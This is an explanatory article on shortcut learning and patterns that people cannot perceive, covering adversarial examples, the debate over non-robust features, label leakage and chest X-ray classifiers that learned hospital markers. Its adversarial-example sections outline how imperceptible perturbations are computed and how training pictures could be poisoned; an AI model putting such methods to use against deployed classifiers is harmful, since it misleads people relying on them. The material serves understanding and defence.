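# Learned signals that people cannot read, and when relying on them helps or hurts

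## Unreadable signals, shortcuts and changing data

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a training procedure can take many thousands of chest X-rays, each labelled with whether the patient had pneumonia, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. A *feature* is any quantity that the model can compute from an X-ray and use to predict the label, such as the brightness of one corner, the texture of the lung or a weighted sum of ten thousand pixels. Some features correspond to things people already look for. Others are *unreadable signals*, patterns that predict the answer although people do not notice them, cannot perceive them or cannot put them into words.

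Some unreadable signals are real regularities that experts had missed. Others are accidents of data collection, and they stop working when the data change. An ordinary test can fail to tell the two apart because of how developers train and test models.

### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, and for each input *x* it outputs a probability for each possible label *y*. Training changes the parameters θ in small steps so as to lower the *loss*, a single number for how badly the outputs fit the known labels. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy:

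L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, taken over N training examples. An example adds almost nothing if the model is confident and right, but a lot if it is confident and wrong.

The input affects this formula only through the probability the model outputs, and the formula has no term for medical relevance. If two models give every training X-ray the same probabilities, one by using the lung and the other by using a mark in the corner, their losses are identical. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which receives pictures and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang,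 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which of them training will find.

Developers usually check a model by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, or overall mix of cases. Such a test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a quirk of the whole collection. As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three features could be used to tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location.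 A model using any of these would pass a test on similar pictures. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

The common score for yes-or-no questions in medicine is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two sick patients get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a model that doubled everybody's risk would keep the same AUC. The AUC can also change with the mix of patients in the test.

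An *external test* uses data from a place, time or population that supplied no training data. It measures how well the model's rule works under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Each external test covers only one shift. If a model trained on one hospital's data is tested at a second hospital whose data has the same quirk, a good score is little evidence that the model will work where that quirk is absent.

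### Ways of being unreadable

A signal may be too faint for people to see. A digital photograph can contain variations in brightness too slight and fine for the eye, but a program can detect them because it reads pixel values as numbers. Geirhos and colleagues include nearly invisible patterns like these among the subtler cues that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has revealed.

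People can also overlook a signal that is in plain view. The horse Clever Hans seemed to understand human language, but careful examination showed that he was responding to the questioner's subtle facial expressions, which the people around him could also have seen. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

Other signals are unreadable because there are too many of them. A program that predicts court decisions may attach a weight to each of 5,000 short phrases and add up the weights of those that occur. A person can read any one phrase and look up its weight, but can't keep the whole sum in their head. A summary that keeps only the ten largest weights is a different rule and probably a worse one.

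People also perceive things they have no name for. Most of us recognize a friend's voice on the telephone within a word or two but could not tell a stranger what to listen for.

Whether people can read a signal has no bearing on whether it is sound. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from the metal token that a hospital's technicians place in the corner of an X-ray is using a shortcut, even though the token is readable. A sign of disease too faint for any doctor to see may be as dependable as a fever. Readability does give people a chance to object. A radiologist who learns that the model relies on the token knows at once that something is wrong, but she has no basis for judging a faint texture.

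### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change, because it is not the rule the designers intended. They reach this definition by narrowing the set of possible rules. Only some rules give the right answers on the training data, and only some of those also work on test data from the same distribution. This last group includes both shortcuts and the intended rule, which keeps working when conditions change.

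The definition of a shortcut depends on what the designers intended and which changed conditions matter, and the data contain neither. Geirhos and colleagues concede the first point, writing that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang emphasise the second. No rule holds under every conceivable distribution, so requiring a correlation to "generalise" without specifying the distributions would rule out every correlation. Whether a correlation counts as a shortcut can depend on whether the new pictures come from another city or another continent.

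Bell and Wang's review of 287 machine-learning papers found researchers using "spurious", a near-synonym of "shortcut", in four senses. In 126 papers it meant a correlation that fails on new data, in 104 one that is irrelevant to the task, in 80 one that does social harm, and in 53 one that a human would not use. Some papers used several senses. Only 12 relied on the statistician's definition, a correlation without causation. Whether a human would use a correlation is a poor test for unreadable signals, since it would class a genuine sign of disease as spurious merely because no doctor uses it. Bell and Wang object that the declared aim in many fields, including medical diagnosis, is to do better than people.

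Attempts to tighten the definition have not produced agreement. *Navigating Shortcuts* finds the account by Geirhos and colleagues insufficient for relating the field's various terms to one another. It starts from a list of features relevant to the task and treats the correlation of any other feature with the label as spurious. A shortcut arises when a model relies on such a correlation. The drawback is that what counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, instead defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* responds that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

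A recent formal version, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), divides the input into a core part and a spurious part and compares two distributions:

- in training, the spurious part carries information about *y* beyond what the core part carries;
- in deployment, given the core part, the spurious part and *y* are independent.

This lets people check whether a signal is a shortcut by comparing two data sets, without understanding the signal, though somebody still has to say what deployment will look like. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut. They describe three lines of work, which identify shortcuts by their failure when the data shifts, by the lack of a causal link, or by how easily tiny changes to the input disrupt them.

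### Confounding, leakage and biased splits

A *confounder* influences both the input and the label, making them correlated without either causing the other. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so night-time brightness predicts tides fairly well. The link is spurious in the statistician's sense but still useful, because the moon will continue to affect both. The prediction would fail under cloud, which dims the night without affecting the tide. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the shortcut feature itself, which here would be the brightness.

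*Label leakage* is information in the input that exists only because somebody already knew or suspected the answer. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied programs that predict the outcome of UK Employment Tribunal claims from summaries of the tribunal's published judgments. Judges write these judgments after deciding the case, so a phrase such as "claimant failed to" in a summary may give the result away. They had a language model pick out 200 suspicious phrases from 5,000 and trained a classifier on those alone. It scored 56 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance over wins, losses and other outcomes. Legal experts with the same summaries scored about 51, and the classifier with all 5,000 phrases scored about 62.

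Removing the 200 phrases before training lowered performance by less than one point. Watson and colleagues read this as a sign that legitimate information remains, but that may be too generous because the list of phrases is rough. On a sample of 30, the language model's judgements matched a law professor's only 53% of the time. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a type of claim than a leaked verdict, and other phrases that do leak the verdict may well have stayed in.

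The same study shows how to avoid a *biased split*, a division of the data that leaves the training and test sets too alike. One judgment decides two or three claims on average, and those claims share a summary of the facts. The researchers therefore kept all claims from one judgment in the same set. If they had assigned claims at random, the facts of many test cases would also have appeared in the training data, alongside the outcome of another claim from the same judgment.

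### Why models and people pick different features

Even with clean data, a person and a network may learn different rules from the same examples. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) compared the two in *Feature blindness*. They made artificial figures out of coloured patches, grouped into segments that formed a solid-looking shape, and asked people to learn which of five categories each figure belonged to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The overall shape predicted the category, and so did a second cue, which differed between experiments: a patch of a certain colour at a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Every cue was clearly visible. They then tested learners on figures with only one of the two cues, to see which one each learner had been using.

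In the experiments on the first three cues, which had 25 people each, participants learned the shape and scored between 20% and 24% on figures that carried only the other cue. The experimenters then made shape less reliable by leaving it out of a fifth of the training figures while keeping the other cue in all of them. People still ignored the better cue (18% to 24%). A standard image network came to rely on the better cue almost exclusively. Earlier training designed to make the network favour shape did not prevent this, even when the experimenters froze 49 of its 50 layers.

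Whole-figure colour was the exception. About half the participants used it when it was as good as shape, and 18 of 25 did when it was better. But hardly anyone learned both cues.

One might suppose that shape was merely distracting people. So the experimenters removed it:

| Only cue available | People's accuracy on new figures |
|---|---|
| Colour of whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average patch size | 52.4% |
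| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. In a last experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told new participants what to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and raised the bonus. Accuracy for the single segment and the single patch stayed at chance. They suggest that the obstacle is working memory, because a participant must extract several colours or positions, hold them, and compare them with past figures and their categories. Pointing out a visible but unnoticed signal may therefore not be enough for people to use it. But the groups in that experiment had only ten people each, and 300 practice figures is far less practice than people get over a career. Malhotra and colleagues do not claim that people could never learn such cues.

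Neural networks do not always favour the most predictive feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They generated inputs of 100 numbers, each made by adding together two hidden features that could be scaled up or down separately. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was at most as reliable, and often less so, but was scaled up to make it easier to extract. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

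When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more prominent one. If it was prominent enough, they relied on it even when it was the less reliable of the two. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, showed little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also derive the bias mathematically, but only for very wide two-layer networks and with several approximations, so it is safest to apply their word "inevitable" only under those conditions.

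Two rules that give the same probabilities have the same loss, but training reaches some rules more readily than others. This helps explain why networks and people rely on different signals. Both trade predictive value against ease of use, but different signals are easy for each. For example, a network can easily use one patch among many, which would strain a person's memory. In pictures, a signal can be easier for a network to use simply because it covers a larger area. A network in the work by Hermann and colleagues relied on the colour of a large circle over that of a smaller square, even though the square's colour was more predictive. With photographs of birds on mismatched backgrounds, accuracy improved when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

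The training procedure also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut and the digit was the intended feature. The networks learned colour early and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, and computing each training step from fewer images weakened it.

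## Image classifiers that learn from patterns too faint to see

An *adversarial example* is an input altered very slightly to make a model answer wrongly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could see no change, but a network that had recognised the panda now labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

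An attacker finds such an alteration by working out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the network towards the wrong answer. The attacker then changes all the pixels a little in those directions and repeats both steps many times, keeping the total change below a fixed limit. Researchers call this projected gradient descent.

Many researchers first blamed overfitting, meaning that the network had memorised chance patterns in its training images. But an adversarial example built for one network often fools others with different designs and training images, and they often give it the same wrong label. Networks that had memorised different chance patterns should not make the same mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that different networks rely on the same faint patterns in ordinary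 photographs, and that these patterns really do predict the label. On this account, an attacker succeeds by reversing them.

### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, which they rescale to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

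E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over inputs and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the class, so a useful feature leans the right way on average.

Now suppose an opponent who knows the class can add a change δ to each input. The opponent picks δ from a set Δ(x) of permitted changes, for example all those below a certain size. The feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

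E[inf_{δ∈Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here "inf" is the lowest value the opponent can reach. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary data, but the opponent can push this average below zero, so that the feature correlates with the wrong class.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness measured relative to mid-grey. Each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than mid-grey in class +1 and 0.02 units darker in class −1, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The sign of a single pixel gives the right class only 50.8% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all the pixels gives it 97.7% of the time. This is because the class shifts the sum by 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 units, while the noise partly cancels and has a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100 units. The sum therefore lies on average two standard deviations on the correct side of zero.

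The opponent now shifts every pixel by 0.04 units against the image's class. Each shift is a twenty-fifth of the ordinary noise in a pixel, but together they move the sum by 400. In class +1, the average sum drops from 200 to −200. Accuracy falls to 2.3%. Under the definitions, the rescaled sum has a usefulness of about 0.89, which the opponent changes to about −0.89.

Suppose the pictures also contain one measurement that people can see, and the class shifts it by one standard deviation. A classifier that uses only this measurement is right 84.1% of the time, or 83.1% if an opponent moves the measurement by 0.04. A classifier that combines the measurement with the pixels in the best way is right 98.7% of the time, but only 8.7% of the time against the same opponent. Training for accuracy favours the combination because the usual loss doesn't account for what an opponent could do.

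Developers who want a sturdier model have to change the loss. In *adversarial training* they let the opponent alter each training image first and then lower the loss on the altered images:

E[max_{δ∈Δ(x)} L(x + δ, y)]

In the example, this would teach the model to ignore the faint pixels, but it would also lower its accuracy on unaltered pictures by nearly 15 points.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

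To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used two collections. CIFAR-10 holds tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, deer and trucks. Restricted ImageNet holds larger photographs of animals in nine groups. The experiment had six steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. They picked a target class for each training photograph. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as taking the next class in the list, so that every cat had the same wrong target.
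3. They altered each photograph, within a small limit, to make the network assign it to its target class. On CIFAR-10 the limit works out at a little over two steps on the 255-step brightness scale, if the change is spread evenly.
4. They relabelled the photograph with the target class. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now carry the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled pictures.
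6. They tested the new network on normal photographs with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned to recognise real cats without seeing a correctly labelled cat, except where a random target happened to be right. The visible content of a picture barely helped predict its label when targets were random, and was misleading under the fixed rule. A network that had learned what cats look like from pictures labelled "deer" would label every real cat a deer and score close to zero. The network trained with the fixed rule scored 43.7%, so the faint patterns must have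 outweighed the visible ones in many photographs.

The scores on Restricted ImageNet are harder to interpret because its groups are uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that the researchers merged into nine groups, so the scores may depend mostly on how well a network recognizes dogs. Neither test used pictures that other people had taken and sorted, so the experiment doesn't show whether the faint patterns would hold for such pictures.

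The same experiment helps explain why the same adversarial examples can fool several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had altered using a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples built for the ResNet-50. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a later commentary, adds that models may do well on standard image collections without using any information that people would find meaningful. Language models can also learn from text that is meaningless to people.

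### Could the labels have leaked?

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations carried weak traces of ordinary, visible cues. For example, altering a picture of a dog towards "plane" might make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. When the target labels are chosen at random, that trace of blue would be the only connection between colour and label, and a network could learn it.

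Goh tested this with ten simple features that he could prove to be robust. After training on the random-target pictures, a linear model using only these features scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. Visible cues therefore explain part of the full network's 63.3%, perhaps more than Goh measured, since a more complex model might extract more of them. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, the same model scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the full network's 43.7% is better evidence for faint patterns than its 63.3%.

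Eric Wallace objected that the first network had just passed on what it had learned. It had trained on correct labels, and that learning shaped the alterations the second network trained on, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but think it supports their view. They argue that if the alterations had carried only features that were useless on real photographs, the second network would have learned those and failed the test.

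The formal definition of a non-robust feature has held up less well than the experiment. In a separate reply, Goh added a useless, easily reversed quantity to a robust feature. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust under the definition, although only its robust part predicts anything. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because it gives every data distribution non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition needs work, but point out that mixtures like Goh's cannot explain the fixed-rule result. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part. The new network would then learn to match the robust part with the wrong label, and would fail on normal photographs.

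### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature at all. He trained a network f to attack, along with ten siblings f_i that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. He then altered each picture so as to lower the sum

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true class)

The sum is low when the picture fools f but the siblings still classify it correctly. When the total size of the change was limited, these pictures fooled f 99.3% of the time. Newly trained networks gave the target class for only 1.7% of them, compared with 82.5% for pictures altered in the usual way.

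Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule, labelling each altered photograph as the class after its true one in the list. A network trained on the usual alterations scored 33.2% on normal photographs, but a network trained on his special alterations scored 2.8%. The second network had learned from the visible content instead, so it applied the same rule to normal photographs and gave the next class in the list for 70.8% of them.

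Nakkiran also built a problem that has no faint patterns to exploit. Its pictures are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Black is −1 and white is +1, so a simple linear rule can withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training early, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust.

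Engstrom and colleagues reply that their claim was that fixing flaws in networks will not get rid of adversarial examples while useful but reversible patterns remain in the data. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's results are compatible with their claim, but leave open how many adversarial examples come from useful features and how many come from flaws.

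Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure this. They trained four sibling networks of the one under attack and compared the siblings' average output before and after each alteration. They then divided this difference by the typical difference between two genuine pictures from the two classes. A result near 1 means the alteration affected the siblings as much as swapping a real cat for a real deer. A result near 0 means it affected hardly any network except the one under attack. They call this second kind of adversarial example, which does not depend on useful features, an *adversarial bug*.

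| Largest change to each colour value, out of 255 | Network's accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks with a result below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest attacks mostly exploited bugs, while the strongest almost never did. Bugs are also easy to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured pictures built by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

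The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much, cut the share of bugs in the weakest attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average size of the alteration needed to change the features that the siblings shared stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

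This measure might mislead if networks with the same design and training data share a blind spot that predicts nothing. Crawford and colleagues partly address this worry by repeating the relabelling experiment. With fixed-rule targets, a new network trained on images with ordinary alterations scored 33.4% on normal photographs, while one trained on images with alterations that did not affect the siblings scored 7.8%. So the alterations that affected siblings did tend to carry useful information. The researchers expect a continuum between bugs and useful features, with many adversarial examples drawing on both.

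The useful features also let an attacker corrupt training. Nakkiran points out that someone could leave every label correct and imperceptibly alter the training pictures towards other classes. Because the class labels are interchangeable, the original CIFAR-10 result implies that a network trained on such pictures would assign 43.7% of normal photographs to a wrong class chosen by the attacker.

### Removing the faint patterns

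If faint patterns make networks fragile, training them on pictures without those patterns should make them less fragile. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in a companion experiment, starting from a network that had been through adversarial training. The next-to-last layer of a network holds the features from which the last layer computes an answer. For each training photograph, the researchers adjusted a random photograph until its features in that layer matched the original's. The rebuilt picture kept the features that the adversarially trained network used. The rest of the picture came from the random photograph and so should not have predicted the label.

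They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt another set of pictures using an ordinary network's features. The sizes below measure the total change across all pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | After changes of up to 0.25 | After changes of up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
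| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the pictures alone gave the new network a good deal of robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that even this robustness is dependable. They used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 4 out of 255. Under these attacks, a network trained on rebuilt pictures got only about 12% right in one comparison. They also tried four different training methods, and the least robust got 0.2% right. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness.

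Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap but explain it differently. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, their adversarially trained network was right 61.6% of the time, while their network trained on rebuilt pictures was right 2.0% of the time. About nine in ten successful attacks on the second network scored above 0.1 on their measure, so most of these attacks had altered features that siblings shared. They infer that the faint patterns had returned. A robust feature may consist of many non-robust ones, and ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures doesn't stop a network from using those parts separately.

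### Do the patterns mean anything?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already proposed such a link in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose. If so, these features should be more reliable than patterns that happen to occur in one collection of images, because photographs of dogs in other collections show the same texture.

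To test whether robust and non-robust features are related, researchers trained networks on relabelled pictures, from which the networks should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on photographs rebuilt from robust networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, networks trained with random targets scored between 21% and 24%, and networks trained with a fixed rule scored between 11% and 14%. On nine groups of ImageNet animals, where guessing evenly among the groups would give about 11%, the fixed-rule networks scored between 22% and 24%.

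This evidence is suggestive but weak. The leakage that Goh found may have raised the random-target scores, and the fixed-rule scores on CIFAR-10 are only one to four points above guessing. Crawford and colleagues found that rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features, so the networks may instead have found the same faint patterns in the test. Springer and colleagues have some separate support. They expected adversarial examples built for a slightly robust network to fool other networks more often than examples built for an ordinary one, on the theory that networks have more of their robust features in common, and this is what happened.

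Li and colleagues argue instead that non-robust features are not truly useful. In their view, a truly useful feature should help under many training methods. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

- contrastive learning, which learns to match two altered versions of the same picture;
- masked image modelling, which learns to fill in hidden patches;
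- diffusion, which learns to remove noise.

They trained networks by each method on the two sorts of rebuilt pictures and fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned. They then compared its accuracy with that of the same method on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on pictures with robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method, while those trained on pictures with non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst method. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest figures were 67% and 13%. Adversarial examples carried over well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly from one training method to another.

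Whether this refutes Ilyas and colleagues depends on what "useful" means. They meant that a feature predicts the label, and the fixed-rule experiment supports them. A training method that doesn't use labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern that is good only for predicting them. The 31% preserved is also better than guessing, which would preserve less than 20% for any method that is normally right more than half the time. Still, a pattern that networks learn only when they train with labels looks less like a general property of cats or dogs.

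Some evidence also suggests that people are not wholly blind to these patterns. Buckner describes a study in which Elsayed and colleagues built altered pictures that could fool people who had only a limited time to look. He also describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial pictures and asked which label a computer would assign to each. People picked the computer's label well above chance. But many of those pictures were nonsense images or contained visible patches, and guessing a computer's label is different from perceiving the patterns that produced it. The evidence on faint alterations therefore comes mainly from the study by Elsayed and colleagues.

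### Artefacts that can still inform

Buckner thinks both sides of this debate have overlooked the possibility that the patterns might be *artefacts*, rather than noise or real properties of the things in the pictures. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, can reveal where a light source was and how strong, but the flare was not in the scene itself. In an example from Buckner's own life, sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. During his time in Germany, the aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

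The Gibbs phenomenon is a closer analogy to what a network does. An engineer can approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps to a new level, the sum overshoots that level. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. An engineer could use the overshoot to locate the jump but would misjudge the signal's height from it. A network also puts its input through many transformations, and some of the resulting features could be by-products of this kind.

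An artefact can be valuable once people understand what causes it. Buckner notes that a naive listener may think a train's horn itself changes pitch as the train passes. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the apparent change to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

A pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that most people cannot. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people can generally trust the features that stand out to them, because evolution shaped their perception to notice what helped their ancestors survive. Buckner accepts that this gives some reason to trust familiar features, but it gives no reason to reject unfamiliar ones, since evolution did not prepare people for tasks such as predicting how proteins fold.

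Buckner suggests two ways of telling artefacts from real features. The first is to study the same data with very different methods, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be a by-product of any one. Results so far are mixed. Non-robust features carry over between network designs, which suggests that they aren't by-products of a single design, but they become much less useful when the training method changes. The second is to intervene on the pattern and see what happens. If changing a pattern in a protein reliably changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Buckner warns that requiring this kind of evidence may be too strict for some sciences.

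### Confident answers from the edge of the picture

Even in unaltered pictures, classifiers can also rely on patterns that make no sense to people. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues at MIT (2021) searched each picture for a small set of pixels that was enough by itself to keep a network confident of its answer. On CIFAR-10, networks remained confident with 95% of the picture hidden, though people could recognise nothing in what was left. On ImageNet, pixels near the border of the photograph were enough to train and test a classifier.

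Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, because the network finds strong evidence for a class where people see none. The patterns are statistically valid within the collection and are enough for high test accuracy, so they do not regard them as noise. For instance, an image's border may show sky or grass that often appears with a certain subject. Averaging the answers of several networks and hiding random pixels during training each reduced the problem. High accuracy on an ordinary test does not reveal it, because the test images come from the same collection and share its patterns.

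## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital

The border of a chest X-ray can reveal which hospital took it. Hospitals use different machines, position patients differently and put different markers on the film. If a disease is more common at some hospitals than at others, a network that recognises the hospital can predict the disease better than chance.

Zech and colleagues reported an early case in 2018, in a network trained to detect pneumonia. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), the network based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals and correlated with how common pneumonia was at each, rather than on the state of the lungs.

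A made-up example shows how much such a cue can raise a test score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have pneumonia, but only 30 of 1,000 at another. A model ignores the lungs and gives every patient at the first hospital the same high score and every patient at the second the same low one. Across all 2,000 patients, its AUC is about 0.74, counting ties as half. If the second hospital had 150 cases, the AUC would be 0.61, and if it had 300, the AUC would be 0.5. The AUC rises with the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates, although the model never gets better at recognising pneumonia. Within either hospital, or at a third one, its AUC is always 0.5.

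### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

In 2020, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors from data in which this gap was as wide as possible. They took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a data set to see what networks learned from it. The positives were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which other researchers had gathered from figures in scientific publications and websites. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at a single American hospital.

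They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network that several published detectors also used. It did very well on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on test data from that collection and badly on the other collection. The Spanish data had seemed safer to train on because the positives and negatives came from one region and the same research team had published both. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

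DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than a shortcut could explain the drop. Simpler models did no better on outside data, so the size of the network did not explain it. Training the network to detect COVID-19 alone, instead of alongside 14 other findings, did not help either. The two collections may also have defined the disease differently. Pictures in publications probably tend to show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs may look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

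### What the networks were using

To find the cues, the researchers made *attribution maps*, which give each pixel a score for its effect on the network's output. They used a method called expected gradients. For pixel i of an X-ray x, the score is

φ_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Here f is the network's output, x′ is a random COVID-negative X-ray from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two X-rays in proportion α and measures how fast the output changes as pixel i of the blend changes. It multiplies that rate by the difference between the two X-rays at that pixel, then averages over many choices of x′ and α.

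The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows that authors drew on published pictures, the image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look at any of these for signs of COVID-19.

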